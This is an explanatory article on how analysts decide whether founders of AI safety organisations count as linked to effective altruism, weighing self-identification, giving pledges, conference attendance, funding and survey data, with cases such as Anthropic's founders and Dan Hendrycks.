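# How analysts decide whether AI safety founders are linked to effective altruism

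## Effective altruism, AI safety founders and what a link means

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and careers. It took shape around Oxford University at the end of the 2000s and at first focused mostly on charities for the world's poorest people. Over the next decade, many members came to see advanced artificial intelligence as one of the most pressing dangers they could work on, and some started organisations. An AI safety founder is someone who started an organisation whose stated aim is to reduce serious harm from AI. Journalists, critics, researchers and members of the movement have all made claims about how many of these founders came from EA.

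Those claims are hard to compare because no list of effective altruists exists. Anyone who calls a founder "EA-linked", meaning that the founder has a tie to EA under some stated test, must first choose the test, such as a pledge to give away income, a conference talk, a grant, a former job or the founder's own word. Different tests count different founders as linked, so they give different figures for the share of the field that is linked to EA.

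### An idea and a community

In *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill, who helped found effective altruism, divides it into two projects. The intellectual project, which he calls a research field, is to work out, with evidence and careful reasoning, how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. As a working assumption, "the good" means everyone's wellbeing, counted equally. The practical project, which he calls a social movement, is to act on the findings.

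Neither project includes a duty to sacrifice. MacAskill left one out partly because the movement's leaders did not want it. In a 2015 survey of them, 80 per cent opposed including sacrifice in the definition and 12.5 per cent favoured it. A person can therefore be an effective altruist in his sense without giving away a tenth of their income, but even giving away half does not make someone an effective altruist if they never ask where the money would do most good.

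MacAskill also acknowledges that he was building a concept more than describing one, and he compares the work to engineering. He wanted a definition that fitted what people in the movement were already doing and that people of many moral views could endorse. A definition broad enough to attract people gives analysts little help in deciding which founders fall outside it. The introduction on the movement's website, *Effective altruism in depth*, is broader still. It lists four principles: attention to scale, impartiality, openness to changing one's mind, and recognition of tradeoffs. Anyone who applies them in looking for better ways to help others is taking part, however much time or money they give. Read literally, that covers a large part of the AI safety field, including people who would object to being counted.

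Another philosopher, Amy Berg, argues for a narrower boundary in *Effective Altruism: How Big Should the Tent Be?* (2018). On her view, EA is committed to the impartial good, and people who efficiently pursue whatever they happen to value do not belong to it. For example, a donor named Anne supports reproductive health charities for very poor women because the cause matters to her personally. Berg writes that Anne's giving may meet EA standards while Anne herself might not. The same distinction can apply to founders. Someone who has never compared one cause with another may, out of scientific curiosity or fear for their own children, start the sort of organisation that EA donors rank highly.

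Neither the idea of effective altruism nor its community clearly settles who belongs. In a 2023 forum post, *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA*, MacAskill used "EA" for the actual people, practices and institutions, and wrote that anyone can call themselves part of the movement. The name is not trademarked, and there is no membership system like the Scouts'. MacAskill named sixteen senior figures besides himself, but added that it was not totally determinate who counted. Surveys do not settle the question either. A 2017 survey of the community drew 1,843 responses, but anyone could fill it in, and MacAskill treats its results as only suggestive.

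### The institutions that leave records

Because there is no membership list, analysts rely on the records of a few institutions. The oldest is Giving What We Can, which MacAskill and a fellow Oxford philosopher, Toby Ord, founded in 2009. People who take its main pledge publicly promise that, until they retire, they will give at least 10 per cent of their income to the organisations they believe can use it most effectively. Giving What We Can's *The 10% Pledge* puts their number at 11,153, far fewer than the "tens of thousands" who, according to the movement's website, apply EA ideas.

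The Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that supports the community, runs the EA Global conferences. Admission is selective and favours people who know the core ideas and act on them, although the Centre's *Connect with others dedicated to doing good better* allows for some who are less invested in EA but whose professional background would help other attendees. The Centre also supports the EA Forum, a discussion site and community blog that opened in 2014, according to its own entry, *Effective Altruism Forum*.

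Ben Todd and MacAskill started 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, in 2011. It publishes advice, a job board and a podcast of long interviews. Its staff describe it as part of both effective altruism and the AI safety community.

The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, which is funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. It was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. When it announced the change, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had directed more than $4 billion across all causes since 2014. Its staff told readers of the EA Forum that nothing about its relationship with EA would change. But Coefficient Giving still kept a little distance, describing EA as a community of people who share many of its goals and noting that it does a lot of work outside the traditional EA causes.

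Two smaller sources of money come up often in founders' histories. EA Funds, a grantmaker inside the movement, ran the Long-Term Future Fund, which made many early grants in AI safety. EA Funds announced in *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* that a Transformative AI Fund was replacing it, so the older name now appears only in past records. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2025, twelve recommenders advised him on a round that the fund expected to distribute $34.92 million (*Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, 2025).

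### Rationalists, and the early money for AI safety

Some of the people who worried earliest about AI came from the rationalist community rather than effective altruism (EA). The rationalists gathered in the late 2000s around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing and the website LessWrong, and shared an interest in reasoning well and avoiding predictable errors of judgement. In 2000, Yudkowsky had co-founded the organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Seventeen people involved in the Centre for Effective Altruism did not settle on the name "effective altruism" until 3 December 2011. An analyst who credits MIRI's founding to EA therefore has the order of events wrong, although the two later became close.

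The rationalist and effective altruist communities did become close. The encyclopedia article *Effective altruism* lists altruist and rationalist communities together in its account of the movement's beginnings, and MacAskill's 2023 post includes "old-time rationalists" among EA's subcultures, along with student activists, academics and major philanthropists. A footnote in his 2019 chapter shows how the two can overlap without merging. Nate Soares of MIRI endorsed the Centre's definition of effective altruism in his own name, but MIRI did not. The Future of Life Institute, which also works on risks from AI, endorsed it as an organisation. A founder who has spent ten years on LessWrong and never cared to compare charities is a rationalist who may or may not also have a tie to EA, which both critics and admirers often fail to check.

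EA added money and recruits to AI safety from the mid-2010s. 80,000 Hours has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016. MacAskill says that in the same year the EA community gave "significant impetus and support" to making technical AI safety a mainstream part of machine learning research. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, from EA Funds, says that few other funders made grants in the area when the Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017. Founders in those years therefore had few other places to apply. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that many EA adherents went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, particularly on safety.

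The effective altruism movement's website describes AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, as a field that EA helped to create. One example listed is the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, described there as founded by "AI pioneer Stuart Russell, and others inspired by effective altruism". This could mean that EA inspired Russell too, or only his colleagues, so someone compiling a list of EA founders could equally well cite it to include him or to leave him out. Membership claims often begin with loose wording like this, which insiders use as readily as critics do.

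### FTX and the price of the name

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was among the best-known donors in effective altruism, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. By August 2022, the Centre for Effective Altruism had received nearly $14 million from FTX's grantmaking arm, the Future Fund, and more than $34.7 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's entry *Centre for Effective Altruism*. Bankman-Fried had also given to 80,000 Hours, according to the encyclopedia article *80,000 Hours*. The organisation reports that it had a long period of interim leadership after the collapse before it appointed a chief executive in January 2024.

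Critics thought the affair reflected badly on the movement as well as on one man. The essay *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023) argues that EA had relied on well-intentioned individuals where it needed institutions to restrain excessive risk-taking. Whether or not that is fair, people now associated EA with fraud, and founders had a new reason not to mention it when hiring, raising money or talking to governments. Trump administration officials attacked EA in 2026, which gave founders a political reason as well.

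Refusing the label doesn't always mean distancing oneself from FTX, because people had reservations about it before FTX collapsed. *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)*, an essay already circulating on the forum in 2014, urged people in the movement to stop calling themselves "effective altruists", partly because the phrase sounds like a boast of successful good deeds when the speaker means "I think these ideas are important". The essay offered "member of the Effective Altruism movement" as one alternative, so a person could decline the original label and still be a full participant. In March 2021, twenty months before the collapse, forum users were discussing their reservations about identifying as effective altruists.

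### Four claims about one founder

When somebody writes that a founder "is EA", the words can carry at least four different claims:

1. The founder is an effective altruist now.
2. The founder was an effective altruist at some earlier time.
3. The founder has ties to EA institutions, through money, work or events.
4. The founder holds views that are common in EA.

An organisation can have ties to effective altruism without considering itself part of the movement. In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI was legally part of Effective Ventures, the pair of charities that also housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and Giving What We Can. Yet MacAskill's post lists it among the projects there that did not consider themselves part of the EA movement or engaged in building it. An analyst who looked only at legal structure would place it at the centre of EA, even though its staff did not see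 it that way.

Shared views are even weaker evidence. The belief most often associated with EA in this field is that advanced AI could destroy humanity, but Nolan and Forlini cite a *Politico* poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of that. An analyst who treated this belief as a sign of EA would have to link most Americans to the movement. Narrower views, such as the view that future generations matter as much as people alive today, are stronger evidence, but many people arrive at those on their own.

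Nobody formally joins or leaves effective altruism, so it is hard to tell whether someone who was once involved still is. A forum post from 2015 stays online even if its writer's views change. If the writer founded a company in 2023, they may no longer have been an effective altruist by then, and the post cannot settle whether they were.

A criterion is an observable fact that an analyst uses to decide whether someone counts as linked. A false positive is someone who meets the criterion but should not count as linked, and a false negative is someone who should count but does not meet it. An invented founder, Ingrid Vale, shows why nobody can apply these terms until the analyst specifies what "linked" means. Vale runs a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. She spoke at EA Global in 2019 and started the nonprofit in 2021 with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. She has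 never taken the Giving What We Can pledge, and she truthfully tells interviewers that she is not an effective altruist and never was.

| Criterion | Result for Vale | If the claim is "she is an effective altruist" | If the claim is "she has ties to EA institutions" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own statement | Not linked | Correct | False negative |
| The pledge | Not linked | Correct | False negative |
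| The conference talk | Linked | False positive | Correct |
| The grant | Linked | False positive | Correct |

Each criterion gets one claim right and the other wrong. A critic who counts Vale as linked because of her grant and a colleague who excludes her because of her denial may agree on every fact about her.

The table also assumes that Vale is sincere. If she privately considers herself an effective altruist and denies it because her donors have read about FTX, every entry in the third column reverses, while the fourth column stays the same. Her talk, her grant and her absence from the pledge list would look the same whether or not she is sincere.

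## What founders say about themselves

The obvious way to find out whether a founder is an effective altruist is to ask. Some people hold that the answer also settles the matter, and their argument has three steps:

1. Effective altruism has no membership roll, so belonging to it is a matter of identity.
2. People know their own identity.
3. So a founder's own word decides whether that founder is an effective altruist.

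One EA Forum user defended a founder who had refused the effective altruist label. The user wrote that nobody has the authority to measure who is an effective altruist, so being one is closer to a social identity that a person can embrace or reject.

The argument also has to assume that founders answer sincerely and mean roughly what the questioner means by "effective altruist". Someone can know what they are and still not tell a reporter. Even with that assumption, self-identification, a person's own statement that they are or are not an effective altruist, is evidence only about what a founder is or used to be. It doesn't change the fact of a past grant or conference talk, as the invented case of Ingrid Vale showed.

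### Belonging without a roll

Even without a membership list, belonging may depend on something other than how people identify. Nobody keeps a list of pianists, but someone who plays the piano every day is a pianist whatever they call themselves. Forum users have argued over whether "effective altruist" is the same kind of word. One, who wrote for the Centre for Effective Altruism, disliked attaching "-ist" to what seemed more like a philosophy or a personal practice. Another replied that people do this all the time, with words such as "deontologist", "feminist", "pianist" and "novelist". The Centre's writer conceded the point but objected instead to "effective", because it adds a judgement of quality, as "great" does in "great pianist".

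On this view, a person may do everything effective altruists do and still decline the name because they sincerely doubt the word "effective". One forum author had taken the Giving What We Can pledge and worked at 80,000 Hours, but did not identify as an effective altruist. Around the end of 2014, the author explained that they were unsure what the name committed a person to. They accepted that a good altruist should use evidence and reason to do the most good with their altruistic actions. But being an effective altruist sometimes seemed to also require devoting a certain amount of one's life to altruism, and nobody had specified how much.

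A second pledge-taker in the same discussion did not identify as an effective altruist either, because they did not feel very connected to the community. They suspected that what people call themselves depends mostly on what their friends call themselves. Plenty of people who call themselves environmentalists do almost nothing for the environment, and others do a great deal without ever using the word. If that suspicion is right, a founder who works among effective altruists is more likely to identify as one than a founder with the same convictions who works elsewhere, so a count based on self-identification partly measures whom founders spend time with.

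A user of LessWrong, the rationalists' website, made the most direct argument against the identity premise by imagining a nominee to the US Supreme Court. The nominee denies ever having belonged to an anti-abortion group, but has done free legal work for one, founded an organisation that gets 90 per cent of its money from another, and gone to many of the movement's meetings. Most people would say that the nominee is lying. The user concluded that whether someone was part of a group is a fact about their history, which a disavowal does not change.

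The comparison works well for past participation but less well as a guide to AI safety. Every group in the nominee's story exists for the one cause the nominee denies supporting, so it is hard to find an innocent explanation for the nominee's record. It is often easy to find one for a founder's, because a person can take an EA funder's money to work on AI, and go to EA conferences to meet other people working on AI, without having any view on whether to compare charities.

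### How well people know their own answer

People's descriptions of themselves can be wrong. In a 2014 survey of the movement, eleven respondents called themselves effective altruists but also said they had never heard of effective altruism, probably because they misread a question. A more common problem is that a thoughtful person's answer depends on how effective altruism is defined.

In *On my relation to effective altruism*, Dahlgren discusses the question at length and answers "Technically, yes". Dahlgren's reasons for saying yes are agreement with the core ideas, about five years of reading, and attendance at conferences and retreats. The reasons against are a much stronger interest in AI safety than in any other cause, a wish to avoid identity markers, and a feeling of not matching the public's picture of an effective altruist. Dahlgren had not signed the 10 per cent pledge or given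 to GiveWell, the charity evaluator. The author who worked at 80,000 Hours had signed the pledge but answered no. An analyst who tried to predict these two answers from conduct would probably get both wrong.

People may also be unsure of their own motives. One forum user listed several possible reasons why "EA adjacent" had sometimes seemed the right thing to say: other members seemed more hardcore, the name might hurt later job applications, and distance might make the speaker more likeable to whoever was listening. The user suspected that much of the motive was concern for status, and that strategy was a more flattering explanation. Someone with such motives can be sincere and still give an answer that depends on the audience.

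A denial can also mislead when the founder and the questioner define effective altruism differently. A founder who thinks of effective altruists as overconfident utilitarians who refuse to consider any other moral view may truthfully deny being one. The questioner usually has something much looser in mind, such as the people who go to the conferences and write on the forum. Anyone who uses a denial as evidence should therefore find out what question the founder was answering, which press quotations often leave out.

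### The remarks to Wired

On 28 March 2025, *Wired* published Steven Levy's profile of Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, told Levy that she was "not the expert on effective altruism". She added, "I don't identify with that terminology", and called it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that it was "not a theme of the organization or anything".

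Two days later, a pseudonymous forum user, burner2 (2025), accused the company of evasion in *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*. The post lists Anthropic's ties to the movement through pledges, jobs, investors and marriage. burner2 accepted that the founders might choose not to identify with EA, and so did not dispute Amodei's self-identification, but objected to the suggestion that no strong ties existed.

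Critics responded differently to each of Amodei's three statements. They mostly accepted that she did not identify with the term, at least by 2025. They disputed that it was outdated, since organisations that her husband, Holden Karnofsky, had helped to found were still active under it. They were most sceptical of her remark that she was not an expert. One commenter pointed to the couple's 2017 wedding website, on which they wrote that they were "both excited about effective altruism". Others replied that being married to an expert does not make anyone an expert, and some thought it unfair to quote a wedding website. The website makes it hard to believe that Amodei knew little about the subject, but it is poor evidence that she was a member even in 2017, because a person can be excited about ideas without joining anything.

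Her defenders also thought the critics were making too much of a few dozen words that a reporter had chosen from a longer conversation. They argued that one odd sentence does not establish a company policy. One commenter heard the remarks as a polite way of declining the subject, which many listeners would not take as a factual claim. Askell had said nothing about her own identity, and her personal website prominently mentioned her Giving What We Can membership, which someone hiding a connection would be unlikely to display. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist, and knows many colleagues who do, wrote that the quotations in isolation gave "a pretty misleading picture". The employee thought Anthropic was far more influenced by EA than almost any other large company, though far less than the movement's own organisations.

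In a later interview, Amodei compared herself to someone who overlaps with a political ideology in some ways but has no political affiliation. Some forum users welcomed this as more accurate, while one thought that only the public relations had improved. A spreadsheet column for self-identification would list both of her answers as "no", although the later one gives much more information about how close she is to the movement.

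### Dan Hendrycks

Dan Hendrycks founded the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, according to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*. A press article described him as "never an EA adherent". This is a broader denial than Amodei's because it covers the past as well as the present.

A LessWrong user drew on public reports to argue that Hendrycks was linked to effective altruism (EA). EA had influenced him since his first year at university, he had gone through a programme at 80,000 Hours, and he had started a safety nonprofit when he could have joined an AI start-up. EA funders had also supported his organisation heavily. In 2023, VentureBeat's *Doomer advisor joins Musk's xAI* reported that over 90 per cent of the organisation's funding came through Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving.

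The account of how he entered the field is the most relevant part, because it concerns his own thinking and comes before he had an organisation to protect. If it is accurate, EA's ideas and careers advice helped steer him into AI safety, so it would be wrong to say he has no connection with the movement. The account does not contradict the denial, because someone can be influenced by a movement without being an adherent of it. A student can take careers advice from people whose philosophy he rejects.

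Hendrycks has also published an article arguing that utilitarianism at AI companies creates a risk of human extinction. *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a forum post by someone who had earlier complained about unfair stereotypes of effective altruists, recommends the article. The poster thought it well informed, and read it as a criticism of EA thinking to the extent that effective altruists are more utilitarian than other people. A reasoned objection is better evidence than a bare denial because it commits the writer to a position that readers can compare with what he has said and done elsewhere.

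Hendrycks may have been using a narrow definition of "effective altruist". A forum user who replied to him took him to imply that an effective altruist must be a strong longtermist, recognise no special obligations to the people close to them, and live in the San Francisco Bay Area while working on AI risk. The user agreed with many of his complaints about that group but thought it was only a small part of the movement. Another user answered that people often stay out of a community because they dislike one part of it, and that an established AI safety researcher with any serious reservations had little to gain from calling themselves an effective altruist.

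In a LessWrong discussion about what honesty requires when talking to the press, one user argued that a newspaper can convey only about one bit of information on this subject, namely whether readers should lump a researcher's views on AI with those of effective altruists. An answer like "adjacent, but that isn't necessary for his argument" won't get into print, however much the speaker explains. On this view, a speaker who must choose between a literally true answer and one that leaves readers with the right impression should choose the right impression. This makes denials harder to interpret for anyone compiling a list of founders, because a denial in a newspaper may reflect a judgement about how readers would misunderstand a yes. Someone who simply wants to hide a link could also use this reasoning as an excuse.

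### "EA-adjacent"

People close to effective altruism who do not take its name often call themselves "EA-adjacent". One forum essayist argued that this habit is a reaction to the collapse of FTX in November 2022. People who would happily have called themselves effective altruists before the collapse began to say "adjacent" afterwards, while working on the same problems for the same reasons. The essayist attributed the change to trauma. Members had watched a student philosophy club grow into a worldwide movement with tens of billions of dollars behind it, and then saw more than half of the money disappear in a few days. They came to believe that outsiders blamed them, although most outsiders had barely heard of effective altruism.

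The timing gives this some support, but several other explanations fit at least some of the people involved.

Modesty is the oldest reason people give for not calling themselves effective altruists. One forum user, commenting on the results of a survey of the movement, wrote that being asked "do you identify as an effective altruist" felt like being asked "do you identify as a good person", and that they would not say yes however much they gave.

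Some people also disliked labels before FTX collapsed. A forum user in Britain recalled that before 2020 many people working in EA areas, including the user, would not have called themselves effective altruists. The essayist was unimpressed by "I don't do labels" because a speaker can always accept a label and say how far it applies.

Some people want to seem unbiased. Listeners may discount a researcher's concerns about AI if the researcher belongs to a movement known for worrying about it. This gives founders who advise governments a practical reason to stay unaffiliated, regardless of any concern about FTX.

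The remaining explanation is disagreement. One forum user, involved since 2012, became "adjacent" before FTX collapsed, after complaining to community leaders about what the user saw as tolerance of racist views and getting a weak response. Others disputed the facts behind the complaint, but the user had still lost trust. At Anthropic the disagreement may be about the company's whole strategy, since many effective altruists doubt that anyone should be building such powerful AI systems. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an "acrimonious split" between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. People on either side of that split have reasons unrelated to fraud for dropping a shared name.

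Each of these explanations predicts a different pattern in a founder's statements. A founder who dropped the name because of FTX should have used it before November 2022 and stopped soon afterwards. One who is modest or dislikes labels should have refused it from the start, and one who disagrees should have stated an objection. An analyst who has only the word "adjacent", with no date or earlier statement for comparison, cannot tell which explanation applies.

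Critics sometimes discount denials altogether. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, describes Anthropic's newly rich employees as "out-and-out effective altruists", "hiding in plain sight", or "at least EA-curious". A category for hidden members can include anyone who denies being one, so whoever uses it needs evidence beyond the person's own words. Some of these employees may well be hiding their views, but without such evidence a sincere outsider has no way to show that they were misclassified.

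### From "effective altruist" to "works on AI safety"

Many people have stopped using the effective altruism name without denying a link to the movement, and now say only that they work on AI safety. A writer on the EA Forum called this a "tidal wave" rather than a "trend", and gave the example of 80,000 Hours deciding to focus its strategy on AI. The essay also describes a retreat held by a renamed EA group, where only three or four of about 25 people were vegetarian and a talk about earning money to give away puzzled the audience. The writer labels that story as fictionalised, so it can be read as an insider's impression but not used to measure the change.

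There are good reasons for the switch. An AI safety organisation can recruit more widely and find more political allies if it does not ask people to accept a moral philosophy first. "Works on AI safety" is also a more accurate description of someone like Dahlgren, who cares mainly about risks to human survival. But the forum writer worried that someone who stops comparing causes may end up pursuing an organisation's success and forget what the organisation was for.

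Effective altruism has no membership list, so leaving it mostly means no longer using the name. Holly Elmore, who had worked at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement, openly left EA to pursue PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. She later argued on the forum that a core group decides what EA is through its money, its teaching materials and the trends it sets. In her view, people who benefit from the name therefore share responsibility for what that group does, and a member who keeps explaining that not all effective altruists are like that should consider whether the name still fits. One reader, who works in global development, asked what leaving would mean in practice. The reader used the name out of a commitment to finding the best ways to help others, and saw no need to sign up to anything else.

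They disagree because Elmore treats EA as a community and her reader treats it as an idea. Someone can leave the community and still believe its ideas. For a claim about who founded the field, when a founder left matters more than how. A founder who called herself an effective altruist in 2019, started an organisation in 2021 and stopped using the label in 2023 was, by her own account, an effective altruist when she founded it, even though she now says she is not one.

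### What surveys have asked

Surveys can avoid some of these problems, because respondents can answer privately and everyone gets the same question. The largest regular one is the EA Survey, which Rethink Priorities runs. For the 2024 wave, the organisers invited anyone who broadly identified with effective altruism or had any engagement with the community. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* found that highly engaged respondents rated AI risk as a higher priority than less engaged ones did. That fits the idea that AI safety draws on the movement's core, but it doesn't show how many people in AI safety belong to the movement, because the survey covers only people who already have some connection with it.

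Rethink Priorities also notes in *Demographics* that nobody can be confident the respondents are typical of people who identify with EA. Many people do not respond, the population is hidden and changes over time, and there is no complete list to check the sample against.

The 2018 wave is more useful on identity because it separated people who accepted the ideas from people who also accepted the name. It asked three yes-or-no questions: whether respondents were aware of effective altruism, whether they broadly subscribed to its basic ideas, and whether they "could, however loosely, be described as" an effective altruist. Of those who said yes to the first two, 2,582 people (90 per cent) accepted the description and 302 (10 per cent) did not. Readers objected that the wording set a very low bar. A person might agree that they could loosely be described as an effective altruist and still answer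 no to "do you identify as an effective altruist?" The 90 per cent is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of this sample who identify as effective altruists.

The pledge-taker at 80,000 Hours was unusual, at least among people who fill in such surveys. In the same figures, about 850 people who accepted the description had taken the Giving What We Can pledge, a third of that group, compared with about 15 people who declined it, or 5 per cent. So around 98 per cent of the pledge-takers accepted the description. A stricter question would have lowered that share, as would reaching people who had drifted away from EA, because they are less likely to answer an EA survey.

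Surveys of people who work in AI safety have mostly covered topics other than their ties to effective altruism. In 2024 the technology company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and, separately, about 250 effective altruists who were not doing technical alignment work. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, which will have missed researchers who read neither. It treated the two groups as separate populations to compare their personalities and moral views. When a reader pointed out that many alignment researchers are also effective altruists, the company agreed that some overlap was unavoidable, but its published results do not give the share of researchers who identified with effective altruism. About 18 per cent of the researchers, only some 22 people, said they were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation, which they may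 not have founded.

Three more recent surveys also did not sample founders and ask them whether they are effective altruists. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveys 111 AI experts, some of them safety researchers, on their familiarity with safety research, their beliefs about risk and their reactions to arguments. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* has respondents who are closer to founders, but it covers risk and timelines. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, has shared figures on the research interests of 719 applicants by gender, but not on whether they identified with EA.

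Analysts have to rely on public statements, which exist mainly for founders prominent enough for a journalist to ask. Suppose a field has 100 founders, all of whom have said publicly whether they are effective altruists, and 50 privately consider themselves to be. If 20 of those 50 deny it and nobody claims the name falsely, the public record gives a share of 30 per cent, and 20 of the 70 founders who said no are false negatives. The record would give the same share if only 30 founders were effective altruists and everyone had answered honestly. While the name is a disadvantage, a founder's yes is strong evidence, much stronger than a no. Before FTX collapsed, when the movement had a great deal of money to give away, some founders had a reason to overstate their ties to it.

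## Pledges, conferences, forum accounts and podcast interviews

An analyst can look for public records of a founder taking part in effective altruism instead of relying on the founder's own word. Most lists of EA-linked people use some mix of giving pledges, EA Global conferences, EA Forum accounts and interviews on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Many of these records were made years before any reporter asked the founder about the movement, so they are harder to adjust to a new political mood than an answer to a reporter.

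Pledges, conferences, forum accounts and podcast interviews require very different levels of commitment. Someone who takes the Giving What We Can pledge promises to donate a tenth of their income for decades. Anyone with an email address can open a forum account, and a podcast guest mainly needs an invitation.

### The 10% Pledge

Giving What We Can recommends charities but lets each pledger choose, so one may give only to malaria nets and another only to AI safety.

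Giving What We Can's *A powerful community of effective givers* lists 11,588 lifetime pledgers, up from 11,153 on the older page about the pledge. The figure includes the few who took the stricter Further Pledge, promising to give away everything above an allowance they set themselves. Another 1,853 people are on trial pledges, which cover at least 1 per cent of income for a fixed period. About 1,100 people took the 10% Pledge in 2025, according to Giving What We Can's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026).

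Giving What We Can publishes a list of its members, with each person's name and the month they joined. In *Why are the names of pledged members made public?*, it compares the list to a petition or a public demonstration. Many pledgers also put a small orange diamond next to their names on social media.

The joining date lets an analyst check whether a founder pledged before starting an organisation. Peter Eckersley, who started the AI Objectives Institute, a research nonprofit, in 2021, joined Giving What We Can in November 2009, the first month on its list and two years before the name "effective altruism" existed. His entry proves an early tie to one of the movement's institutions, but a pledge that old is weak evidence of what he thought when he founded the institute. He died in 2022, and his name remains because Giving What We Can keeps lifetime members on the list after they retire or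 die.

The pledge is the hardest of the four traces to dismiss. A founder who has taken it and earns $150,000 has promised to give at least $15,000 a year, so a wish for friends' approval is unlikely to be the only motive. The pledge also seems to change what people do. Scott Alexander writes in *Contra DeBoer On Movement Shell Games*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that he probably wouldn't donate much if he hadn't taken it. However, the list of pledgers records only promises. Members log their donations on a personal dashboard, so outsiders cannot tell who still gives and who stopped years ago without resigning.

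An analyst who assumes that pledgers are effective altruists would wrongly count the pledge-taker at 80,000 Hours who did not identify as one. Matching names can also produce false positives. The public list includes common names, such as Mark Lee and David King, but no contact details or employers, so an analyst searching for a founder with a common name may find a different person.

False negatives are much more common. About two-thirds of the people who accepted the description "effective altruist" in the 2018 survey had not taken the pledge. Others took a pledge but do not appear on Giving What We Can's list. According to the organisation's *Our Community*, trial pledgers drop off the list automatically when their term ends, and 5,726 people have completed a trial. A founder who pledged 5 per cent of her income for two years, and gave it, would therefore no longer be listed. Members can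 also use initials or a pseudonym, or ask for anonymity, for example because they work in a sensitive occupation. Some have asked for their data to be deleted, which does not necessarily mean that they gave up the pledge.

### Other promises to give money away

Journalists use "pledge" for several largely unrelated promises. Only Giving What We Can's pledge specifies that donations go to effective charities.

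| Promise | Who makes it | How much | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% Pledge | Anyone | At least 10% of income until retirement | Organisations the pledger believes are most effective |
| Giving Pledge | Billionaires | Most of their wealth | Charitable causes |
| Founders Pledge | Entrepreneurs | A share of what they make from selling their company | Charities of the member's choice |
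| Anthropic co-founders' promise | Seven people | 80% of their equity in Anthropic | Philanthropic causes, not yet chosen |

Signing the Giving Pledge should not count as evidence of a link to effective altruism, because signers can hold any view about which charities are best, or none. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched the pledge, and its signers include Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Larry Ellison, according to Fore (2026) in *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the largest donors in effective altruism, also signed it.

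Bill Gates is a good test of whether signing a pledge links someone to effective altruism. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander leans towards calling Gates an effective altruist because he follows the philosophy, though he does not associate with the social group. Alexander admits that this answer is awkward and would mislead people without further explanation. His argument depends on how Gates chooses causes and does not rely on Gates having signed the Giving Pledge.

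The Founders Pledge is closer to the movement. The charity that runs it researches giving opportunities much as EA organisations do, and entrepreneurs have pledged $12.8 billion through it. Luke Freeman, who led Giving What We Can from 2020 to 2024, belongs to both. But a member may join for help with tax and paperwork and then give the money to their old school. Membership is a reason to look further into a founder's giving, but it isn't enough on its own to establish a link to effective altruism.

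Anthropic's seven co-founders are the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei announced that all seven would give away 80 per cent of their wealth. The company's filing for its stock market listing that October described a slightly narrower pledge, to give 80 per cent of their personal equity in Anthropic to "philanthropic causes" (quoted in Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

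At the listing price in November, that equity was worth $112 billion, about 277 times what Giving What We Can's members have donated through their pledges since 2009. The founders' promises are still a looser commitment than those pledges. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the company told investors that the promises were revocable and not legally binding, and that the founders had not settled the timing, amounts or recipients.

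Amodei justified the promise by arguing that a concentration of wealth could "break society" and that rich people have an obligation to help prevent it. He did not use the movement's terms, and many philanthropists with no interest in comparing charities would accept his argument. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that at least one co-founder was about to donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children (AsiaOne, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026).

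The same article has better evidence of EA thinking. Kaplan recalled that when he and Amodei were doctoral students, they spent a car journey discussing "thoroughly investigating what kinds of charitable causes could do the most good". That is close to MacAskill's definition of EA as an intellectual project. An analyst who wants to link the two men to EA ideas should cite this conversation rather than the 80 per cent promise. That promise also doesn't show which of the seven founders have taken the 10% Pledge.

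### Attending EA Global and speaking at it

People apply to attend EA Global by describing their work and plans. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's events team, one staff member reads each application, and one or two more look at borderline cases. They mainly consider how well the applicant understands EA's core ideas and whether the conference would help the applicant, or help them to help others, in a career that fits those ideas. Applicants may disagree with common EA views if they explain why. Starting an organisation does not guarantee a place, and one of the team's examples of a weak application is somebody who writes "I plan to start an AI safety organisation" and gives no details or relevant experience.

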